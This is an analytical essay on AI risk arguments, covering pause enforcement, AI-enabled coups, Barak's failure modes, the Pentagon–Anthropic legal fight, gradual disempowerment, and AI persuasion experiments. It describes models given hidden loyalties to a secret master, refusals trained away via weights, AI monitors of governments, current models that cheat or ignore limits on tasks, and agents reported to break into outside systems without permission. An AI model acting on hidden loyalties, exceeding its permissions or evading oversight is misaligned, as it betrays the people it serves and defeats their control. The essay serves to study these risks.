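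Kokotajlo accepts that the cost of destroying the data centres would be huge, and told 80,000 Hours that it should be, so that no country would do it over a trade dispute. Asked whether he worried that both sides might refuse to accept that cost, he said yes. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval, but that would give AI the kind of decision that an off switch is supposed to leave to people.

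Davidson's other suggestion is better. Governments could stop the growth in chips and let algorithms improve slowly instead. They could add chips later if that turned out to be safer, but if they built the chips first, nobody would want to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of them to change course. One drawback is that secret projects can steal algorithms much more easily than chips. Another is that developers might have to rely on smaller models whose reasoning is harder for people to read. Plan A says a version that limits compute deserves its own full scenario, and Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer.

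So the objection is serious for plans that let chips accumulate, but much weaker for a pause that also limits chip production. How a pause ends also matters. Carlsmith would rather have limits continue at every stage, with developers allowed to go a little further each time they meet the safety standard, than have a single halt followed by unrestricted development.

### What a pause would cost

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, made the case for restraint in a 2026 essay. In his view, anyone who accepts that humanity might lose control because developers ran out of time for safety work, but still rules out slowing down, is planning to die in those cases. Following Grace, he argues that two rivals may each prefer to hold back if the other does, as in the trust game that Roussel and colleagues describe.

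Carlsmith also takes the harm from delay seriously. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and safe superintelligence might have saved many of them. He adds a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as an engineered pandemic. If a year of safety research would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 17%, that reduction of three percentage points would easily outweigh both dangers. Several years later, another year might cut the risk only from 5% to 4.7%. People alive today would then be better off on average if development went ahead, although waiting would still improve humanity's long-term chances.

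The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar calculation in 2026, counting only the interests of people alive now, and favoured a delay of at most a few years. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and would accept a longer delay. But on either view, waiting for something like a mathematical proof of safety would be a mistake, however slowly the research was going. These calculations also assume that the pause works and that people can end it when they choose.

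A pause in AI development may be harder to end than it sounds. Within one country, a company can show its safety evidence to a regulator that keeps its secrets. But American officials would assume that anything they showed to an international body with Chinese staff would reach Beijing. Carlsmith sees no easy way to solve this. The countries could share their secrets, as Plan A proposes, but the leader would have to give up its advantage in algorithms. Or they could ban all further development, but then they could not restart, however much progress they made on safety.

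### Cheats and enforcers

A pause could favour whoever is least willing to obey it. Carlsmith calculates that, at the 2024 study's rate of improvement, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. At Ho's tenfold rate, they would catch up in one year and two years respectively. Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could probably keep anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

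Kokotajlo replies that people who fear small secret projects should fear an open race even more, because if a project with 1% of the world's compute could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do it in a few months. That is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't make the secret project any less dangerous. Under Plan A, such a project could also read everyone else's published research. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic wanted to criminalize sharing important advances. The authors answered that secrecy would stop the public from judging whether AI was safe. Another commenter added that if only American and Chinese officials knew an efficient recipe for superintelligence, each government could secretly use it.

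Enforcing a pause takes power that somebody could abuse. Counting chips mostly means inspecting factories and data centres, while restricting algorithms means watching people. Barnett suggests keeping track of leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, which is feasible partly because there are still few of them. Carlsmith thinks that an enforcement system able to rule out every secret project would quickly become "extremely scary in itself", much more so than one that only controls compute.

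No neutral body has the authority to regulate great powers the way America's aviation authority regulates aircraft makers, certifying their aircraft without building any itself. The job of regulating AI could therefore fall to one dominant country or to a single international AI project, and either would have enormous power over everyone else. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. MIRI thinks the danger is fairly low if countries build the off switch together before any of them has a decisive advantage. That may be right, but the danger would grow the longer a pause lasted. As the compute needed for dangerous AI fell, inspectors who had started with a few hundred data centres would have to search universities, offices and eventually homes.

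## The case that a few people take control first

Some researchers think a small group could gain dangerous power over everyone else by controlling AI that does what it is told, as much power as inspectors would have if they could search homes for AI chips. Everyone else would then lose control of the transition to this group, perhaps years before anyone faces an AI system with goals of its own. If the new rulers also used AI to enforce their decisions, they might stay in power far longer than any past regime.

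### How AI could replace a ruler's helpers

Seizing power has always taken many people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) extends Aschenbrenner's worry about dictators with obedient robots to established democracies and to plots by a very small group or even one person.

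A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. This could happen gradually and for ordinary reasons. An army might automate its drones to save soldiers' lives, and a government might automate its tax office to save money. If these systems are designed to always obey the person at the top, that person might one day give an illegal order after everyone who would have refused it has been replaced.

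Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing or blocking it. If they decide independently, the plot has about a 0.004% chance of getting past them all. If it needs only ten people because AI does the rest of the work, the chance is about 90%. Real people don't decide independently, and many will join a coup they expect to succeed, so the example exaggerates how well they protect a country. But copies of one AI model are much less independent than people. If one copy obeys an illegal order, the others probably will too, so whether AI would help a coup depends largely on whoever trains the model.

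Someone in charge of training a model could give it a hidden loyalty. The model would pass its customers' tests and work normally for them, but side with its secret master when it mattered. An army might unknowingly buy such a model. Like other faults, the loyalty might also spread to successors the model helps build.

A small group could also gain power openly at first if it had better AI than anyone else. Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI that is superhuman at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Senior executives or officials might use an unreleased model to win contracts and elections, and turn to force only when nobody could resist. Recursive self-improvement makes this more likely because it could turn a small lead into a large one.

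### Why obedient AI doesn't remove the danger

A solution to the alignment problem would work just as well for developers who intend a coup, who could use it to make an AI system secretly and reliably loyal to them. It could also make a coup more tempting, because plotters would no longer have to worry, as they would today, that an AI system might misunderstand them or turn on them.

Developers can train models to refuse to help with a coup. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against this kind of misuse and to check their models for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model can't control them all. But someone with access to a model's weights can train the refusals away, so a company needs safeguards against its own leaders as well as outsiders.

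Human plotters could also make an AI takeover more likely. One commenter in the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* thought that attempting a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust AI to do the work and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. The commenter granted that a successful coup might look like evidence that alignment works, since the AI would have seized a country and then handed it to the person who asked for it.

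### Barak's bad outcomes

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, lists concentration of power among a few people as one of several overlapping kinds of very bad outcome. The others are catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, a shift of world power toward authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" with no single cause.

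He is fairly hopeful about defending against people who misuse AI for hacking. Software has many security holes partly because companies earn more from adding features than from fixing bugs, and cheap AI programmers would let them do both. A small hospital could also afford round-the-clock AI security staff. He is less sure about biological weapons. As open-weight models improve, a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions only delays misuse, and he would use that time to develop better vaccines, detect outbreaks early and screen DNA orders.

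On loss of control, Barak thinks current models show "bounded misalignment". They may cheat or ignore obvious limits to finish a task, but they don't pretend to do it while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If he is right, one AI system can monitor another without much risk that the two will collude. He can't rule out that more capable models will start to scheme. He expects misalignment to either grow or shrink when AI helps build its successors, because it would stay level only by a remarkable coincidence. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink.

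He also wants America and its allies to stay ahead of China, mainly by building more data centres and power plants. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

Barak doubts that AI could create a permanent underclass in a democracy, even by making most human labour worthless, because voters who were suffering would force the government to respond. He therefore worries less about this common fear than about whether democracy itself would survive. Laws that limit governments don't anticipate AI that can identify anonymous people or make millions of decisions about citizens. Legislatures and courts are adopting AI more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check. And if only a few people can use the best models, they may gain a large political advantage.

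### Oversight or good character

One proposed defence is to give AI such good character that it would refuse to help anyone seize power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values the company wants the model to have, includes a section on this. Barak likes the intention but thinks good character would fail as the main defence.

Barak gives the example of Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents about American surveillance. He believes the leak helped civil liberties, but he wouldn't want an AI system to make such a decision, and he thinks it would be undemocratic for a company to build one that could. An AI system also has too little information about its situation. A human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour, while a model on a classified network may have access to only a small part of a plan. Armed forces will also want systems that follow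 clear rules, so he expects strong pressure for models that refuse less.

Barak would rather use AI to watch the government. Officials could let an AI monitor read far more secret material than they would show any human inspector, because they could erase its memory afterwards. Nobody could hide wrongdoing from the monitor by burying the evidence under thousands of documents. But this works only if legislators, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens have access to strong models too.

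Barak's argument is more convincing against AI that leaks secrets than against AI that refuses to take part. A refusal gives the AI no new power, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd without knowing the whole plan. An AI with a limited view would still make mistakes, and a mistaken refusal during a war could get people killed. Oversight can also fail, because the government being watched may control what the monitor sees. Refusal and oversight would probably work better together than either would alone, and Barak accepts that an AI's character matters.

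### Many causes at once

Barak guesses that if the transition goes badly, the most likely cause is a "hot mess". He compares it to the First World War, which none of the countries involved expected to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and opposition slows the building of data centres. Companies save their scarce compute for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack, and the US government panics and stops the general release of new models, so only the developers and security agencies still have the best AI. China starts a secret project, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

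Only the last step in this story is catastrophic. People in the story learn how capable the secret models are because some of the models act in the outside world without permission. OpenAI's agents did much the same in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The guess is hard to test because almost any disaster seems to have had many causes once historians have studied it. Still, someone who expects several causes has to consider how each remedy affects the others, instead of just looking for the best remedy for a single cause.

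### Who should have the best models

Limiting access to the most capable models makes it harder for terrorists and criminals to misuse them, but it also gives the few people who still have access an advantage over everyone else. Openly releasing a model's weights has roughly the opposite effects.

The following figures are invented, but they show how the two risks might trade off. They assume that the risks are independent.

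| Who can use the best model | Catastrophic misuse | Seizure of power | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, through open weights | 6% | 1% | 6.9% |
| The public, through a monitored service | 2% | 1% | 3.0% |
| Only the developer and the government | 0.5% | 4% | 4.5% |

In this example the monitored service is safest. But if restricting the model to the developer and the government raised the risk of a seizure of power to only 2%, restriction would be safer. The two options are equally safe when that risk is about 2.5%, and nobody can measure it that precisely. So people who agree on how dangerous a model is could still disagree about who should have it.

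In April 2026, Anthropic announced a programme that offered its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, and it later gave government partners access. This gave defenders a chance to fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools, but it also meant that a private company decided which organisations would get a powerful technology first.

Barak favours wide access with close monitoring. He imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who wants to use an American model for an illegal project. The officer may as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but trying is much riskier if the company might detect the attempt and expose the plan. He adds that military work and AI research are the riskiest uses of AI, and that mistakes there are easier to miss. He thinks that if a model is safe enough for those uses, a company should be able to make it safe enough for the public.

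That last step is doubtful, as Barak partly admits, because a public service faces far more attackers. If one in a million of ChatGPT's nearly one billion users wanted to use it for something terrible, that would be nearly a thousand people. Barak works for the company that sells ChatGPT, although he was giving his own opinion. His case is strongest against a permanent restriction, since a delay of a few months could help defenders without leaving the public far behind. Governments could also share a restricted model among several bodies that check one another, such as a legislature, the courts and independent inspectors. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend giving several groups access to the most advanced systems.

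### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who may set limits on a military AI system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance.

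On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or invoke a law that could force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces.

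Hegseth labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on the label that relied on a law about sabotage by an "adversary". She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. Anthropic couldn't see, change or shut down Claude once the military had installed it, and had no technical way to enforce the two contractual limits. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

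The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned a 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person", adversary or not. The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. An argument over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority worried about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

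According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions but held that the law doesn't require bad ones. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate and deceptive subversion, which is very different from a contractor openly enforcing limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

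On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

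Either result should trouble someone who fears a seizure of power. If the government can punish a supplier for refusing to help with mass surveillance, companies will be a weak check on a president who abuses AI. But if companies can set the limits, unelected executives will have a say in what an army does, and their influence will grow as the army relies more on AI. Even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't prevent the disputed uses, since Hegseth said he had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. A law on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance would bind the Pentagon and every supplier. Barak likewise thinks the democratic process, not AI companies, should decide how government uses AI.

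### Whether company heads should set the pace

The same objection applies to company heads who want to decide how fast AI develops. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, he proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. He also wanted common rules for developers in democratic countries and coordination with China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't think he should design the system that oversees his own company. Karpf argues that each proposal would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public.

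Karpf's main example is the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who shares an office with Anthropic's engineers and earns a fifth as much will probably apply for a job there eventually. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. He would rather have government agencies enforce the law and make AI companies pay for the harm they cause.

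Karpf makes a good case for public enforcement, but some of his criticism applies to governments too. Officials also leave for better-paid jobs in industry, and a government that wants AI for its own purposes may not be a neutral regulator, as the Pentagon dispute suggests. A rule can be good even if a company has a commercial interest in it, but that interest is a reason for someone else to write the details and for the company to have no power to cancel them.

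### What else a coup would need

Successful coups in rich, long-established democracies are extremely rare, and software alone would not be enough to carry one out. Most soldiers are still human, and robots need factories, fuel and repairs. Data centres need electricity, which workers at a power station can cut off. Other countries might intervene, and citizens might ignore orders from a government they consider illegitimate. Replacing all these people with AI would take years of visible preparation, which would give others time to react.

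This objection applies more strongly to the head of an AI company than to a president who already commands an army. An elected leader who wants to stay in power illegally may not need robots at all. Barak has written about a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", meaning AI tax officials who would never leak, protest or resign if a government ordered them to target its opponents. Such a leader could weaken the opposition through audits and prosecutions long before automating the army. The good record of rich democracies also comes from a time when people had to carry out every such order.

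Institutions might adapt. Legislators could require human approval for certain decisions, and courts could use AI to keep up with the executive. Governments responded to COVID-19 within weeks but have taken decades to act on climate change, so Barak doesn't assume they will react to AI in time.

The Pentagon dispute is mixed evidence. Lin struck down one of the government's actions within six months, which is fast for a court. But in April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other action while it considered the case. As Clearinghouse recounts, the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. Adapting also depends on people who may not want to adapt. A president whose party controls the legislature might prefer officials who never object, and that party might not want to outlaw them.

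## The case that human influence drains away without a takeover

Most people could lose their say over the future even if nobody tried to take it from them. This gradual disempowerment would require only that companies, governments and ordinary people keep choosing AI over human workers because it is cheaper or better. Each choice can be sensible, but together they could leave people with little influence over the economy, culture or the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

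*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but no longer affect where civilisation goes. It counts this loss of influence as permanent only if humans have no realistic way to regain it. People delegate work all the time without permanently losing influence. A patient who lets a surgeon operate, for example, can choose a different surgeon next time.

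### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
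4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so losing influence over one makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

The second claim is the most original. A factory owner who cares nothing for the workers must still pay them enough to turn up. People rarely think of this need for workers as a form of human influence, because every society so far has had it.

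The fourth claim doesn't depend on anyone losing a job. A gambling company already profits from addicts, and AI that tailors offers to each customer could help it find more of them.

The sixth claim is the biggest leap, because the first five could all be true in a world where people lose a lot of influence but keep enough to live as they like.

### Work, money and culture

Wages give most people their influence over the economy. Workers spend their pay on what they want, and companies compete to supply it. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, more of the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and companies have more reason to sell to those owners and to each other. Competition also pushes managers to hand decisions to AI, because a company that lets AI choose its suppliers and set its prices may take customers from one that insists on human approval.

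People might eventually have to bid against AI companies for basic goods. If a data centre can earn 40 cents from a unit of electricity, a household that can pay only 20 cents will be outbid.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, especially praises the point that cultures have had to keep people alive and productive to survive. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. But if AI can run the economy and write songs, sermons and political arguments, an idea could spread widely even if it is terrible for the people who hold it.

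Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, later helped look for early signs of disempowerment in individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude on whether they could lead users to believe false things, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their own values. The most common severe cases were those that could lead to false beliefs, and they made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users had Claude write all their messages to a romantic partner and apparently sent them word for word.

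Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although that may be because different people were giving feedback. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. These ratings fit the fourth claim, since a company that trains its models to earn good ratings could make such conversations more common without meaning to. But someone who lets Claude write love letters can still vote and spend money, so the study provides little evidence about people's influence over society.

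### A state that stops needing its taxpayers

A government's budget illustrates the argument. Suppose a country has a total income of 1,000 and taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. AI then triples total income but halves total wages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 300 |
| Profits | 400 | 2,700 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 90 |
| Tax from profits | 80 | 540 |
| Wages' share of tax revenue | 69% | 14% |

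The government now collects 2.4 times as much tax, so it could easily afford to give every citizen a decent income. But it has less to gain from helping them. A training programme that cost 15 and raised wages by 10% would now bring in 9 in extra tax, down from 18 before the change. If the government instead spent 15 on a power station for data centres, and this raised profits by 5%, it would collect an extra 27, up from 4 before the change. A finance minister who looked only at the budget would have chosen the training programme before the change and would choose the power station now.

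Protest also becomes less effective. A strike that stopped half of all wages for a year would once have cost the government at least 35% of its revenue, and probably more, because idle factories make no profits. Now it would cost about 7%. If a single AI company earns a third of all profits, it pays 180 in tax, twice as much as all workers combined. Its threat to move abroad would worry the government more than the strike would.

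In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, summed up the worry as "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries mainly because free people with property produced the most growth. If people's only income were a government payment, he expects many would become something like full-time activists, because persuading the government to pay them more would be their only way to get ahead.

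*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a country to rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil instead of from taxes on their citizens' work. Its examples are Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and it claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. But those citizens have little say in who governs them, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

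Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. If so, the order of events matters, which supports the paper's main recommendation to tax AI now, while governments still need their citizens.

### How one loss leads to another

A company that dominates the economy can pay for lobbying and advertising. The lobbying might win it weaker regulation, and the advertising might persuade voters that the regulation was never needed. With fewer rules, the company earns more and can spend more on both. This is the fifth claim, and it is why Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could defend each part of society separately.

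*Disempowerment spirals* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which losing some power makes it harder to resist losing more. Its main example is a city that slowly falls under the control of organised crime. The criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, which makes their next crimes easier to get away with. HIV similarly destroys the immune system that should fight it.

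A threat can make people worse at working out what is wrong, cooperating, or carrying out a solution, and AI could do all three. For example, voters might rely on biased AI summaries of the news, distrust each other too much to form a movement, and then find that the ministry they want to reform can't function without its AI supplier.

Suppose a problem grows by 20% a year, and institutions can remove 20 units of it each year. They can shrink any problem smaller than 100 units. Now suppose the problem also weakens the institutions, so that each unit of it reduces the amount they can remove each year by 0.1 units. They can then shrink only problems smaller than about 67 units. A problem of 60 units shrinks to 58 in the first year and is gone within nine. A problem of 70 units grows only to 71 in the first year, but reaches about 113 after ten. In the first year, it would be hard to tell which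 problem would keep growing.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call this limit the critical threshold, which is close to what Kokotajlo means by the point of no return. They suspect that most existential risks, including most from AI, involve such a spiral, but they admit, "We don't have a tight argument". They also mention the possible objection that humanity may never have had enough control over large events to lose it in this way.

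Their earlier essay, *The Choice Transition* (2024), addressed that question. Nobody chose most of the forces that shape history, such as market competition and arms races. People can plan a vaccination campaign, but they are bad at deciding what international politics should look like in 50 years. The choice transition is the point when some person, group or AI system becomes able to steer these forces deliberately and decide which new ones may emerge. Whoever gains this control would need to see far ahead, care about the long term and be able to coordinate, and would probably keep it.

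AI could bring the choice transition closer by improving forecasts, or by negotiating on behalf of people who don't have time to talk, but it could also strengthen the forces that nobody chose. Today a company can be a little kinder than its competitors and still survive, partly because the competitors also employ people with consciences and can't expand quickly. Companies run by AI might not be limited in either way, which would make it hard to keep any value other than growth.

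Gradual disempowerment is roughly what happens if the blind forces gain from AI before deliberate steering does. The remedy is to control all these forces, but a group strong enough to do that could also permanently impose its values on everyone. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas would prefer a broad coalition to gain this control first, but they think that probably isn't feasible yet. One reader doubted that anyone could gain it, since that would mean controlling every kind of competition forever.

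### Persuasion tools

All these defences depend on people's ability to reason together about what is happening. In 2020, Kokotajlo argued that AI could damage that ability long before it became generally intelligent. He expected better tools for analysing audiences, choosing what people read, talking to them directly and coaching human persuaders. He thought progress would be slow and defences would improve too, so public reasoning would get only somewhat worse. Even that could make it harder for society to notice and deal with the dangers of AI.

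He was especially worried that people would use these tools on themselves and their allies to become more committed to what they already believed. Ideologies would then become harder to leave, and those with the most data and money would have the best tools. He gave a 5% chance that this problem was more important than the alignment problem.

Kokotajlo originally called this a kind of AI takeover. A reader questioned the label because Kokotajlo seemed to be describing either people gaining power or a society losing its judgement. He replied that the label "was a mistake in retrospect", though he still thought it fitted an extreme case where a persuasion tool gives a group inhuman goals and the group then conquers everyone else. Another reader thought the problem had little to do with AI, because any big change in technology affects which values spread. Kokotajlo largely agreed, but thought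 technology might now be changing too fast for ideas to adapt.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how persuasive AI is by having 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about a political issue. Models told to be as persuasive as possible moved people about 8 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with a control group. Models told to use plenty of facts and evidence moved them nearly 11. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point.

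In one of these experiments, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained after a month. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. With extra training, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o, so keeping the largest models private wouldn't prevent this kind of persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points, and AI moved people 4.6 points more. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Many came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they were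 still less persuasive than the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. People were also very bad at noticing when a persuader's claims were false.

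In the last experiment, AI and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 7. But four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. In the experiments on opinions, the AI's effect also fell, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

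*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a company could secretly use a chatbot to change people's political views. The researchers had 3,160 American voters use a chatbot they had built for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which the researchers estimate is equivalent to about one percentage point in a referendum. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved a separate group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

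The hidden version had few chances to persuade anyone, because it raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned. It also did little to persuade the users who did see it mentioned. If one user in a hundred has a conversation that shifts the vote by 21 points, the average shift is only about 0.2 points.

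These results are good evidence that one hidden instruction wouldn't quickly turn a population against its own views. They are much weaker evidence about what Kokotajlo or Kulveit and colleagues feared. Velez and colleagues studied one issue for two months, using a deliberately restrained instruction and no special training. Kokotajlo worried mainly about people using persuasion tools to strengthen their own beliefs, which none of these experiments tested.

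The experiments also don't show what would happen if every party, company and government had a persuasive AI. Their efforts might largely cancel out, or each side's supporters might stop listening to anyone else. Hackenburg and Wagner's team suggest that power could shift to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for, although cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with rich ones. People could also lose influence without changing their opinions, if nobody with power needed to care what they thought.

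### Whether votes and property are enough

People would still have their legal rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents and considers the objection that these corporations would speed up disempowerment. It answers that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could tax AI and give the money to people who lose their jobs. Other critics compare the future to retirement, in which people live comfortably on savings and pensions without working.

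Defenders of the paper reply that it may be hard for ordinary people to own a share of the whole economy, particularly if much of the growth happens in companies whose shares they can't buy. Suppose someone's savings grow by 5% a year while an AI-driven economy grows by 30%. After ten years that person is 63% richer, but their share of the economy has fallen to about an eighth of what it was. The smaller share matters if they are competing with AI companies for things like land or political influence, which won't become much more plentiful.

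Votes are a stronger defence than savings. Democracies spend a great deal on pensioners who pay little tax, which the finance minister in the earlier example would never do. But pensioners have children who work, those workers expect to retire one day, and pensioners vote in states that still depend on workers. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think elites would have less reason to share power if they no longer needed workers' cooperation. No democracy has had a population it could do without, so neither side can point to a precedent.

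### Whether people would correct a slow loss

A slow decline should give people time to react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves this reaction out, because it describes many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that make them better. In its account, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many people whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to go in different directions, which makes a single worldwide loss of influence less likely.

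He instead expects fierce conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced, perhaps before AI is capable enough to cause the disruption they fear. The Luddites lost a similar conflict. Workers won much more later through unions and elections, when factories still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolt, although Jedlička complains that they barely develop the point.

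The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In Velez's experiment, people who used the persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it, which is the kind of correction Jedlička has in mind. But the Claude users in Sharma's study gave higher ratings to the conversations that put their judgement at risk. People may resist AI that pushes them in a direction they don't want, but still welcome AI that makes their decisions for them.

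Kulveit and colleagues don't think the loss of human influence is inevitable. They want researchers to measure how much influence people still have, and governments to limit AI's role in important decisions and strengthen democratic institutions. They also want research on how to keep a whole society, and not just each AI system, working for people. Many of these measures have the same weakness as one country slowing down on its own, because a country that insists on human decisions could fall behind one that doesn't.

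### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

If everyone had an AI adviser that served them faithfully, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them respond. Voters wouldn't need to understand the whole economy if their advisers did. One of the paper's authors replied in an online discussion that companies and governments, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI. An AI system that serves those organisations perfectly will help people only as far as the organisations do.

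Another defender of the paper imagined an adviser that politely tells its user that the way out is a massive reform of the government. It adds that it can't help with anything that might destabilise the government, because government-approved systems are monitoring it. Someone else pointed out that an aligned adviser might offer to build a successor that is more capable but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. A user who is losing to competitors might accept. If this happened five times, the chance that all five successors were aligned would be 59%.

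According to Robert Wiblin's summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%, and thinks people could lose control of the future even if AI reliably did what its operators wanted. But in reply to a critic, he agreed that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough.

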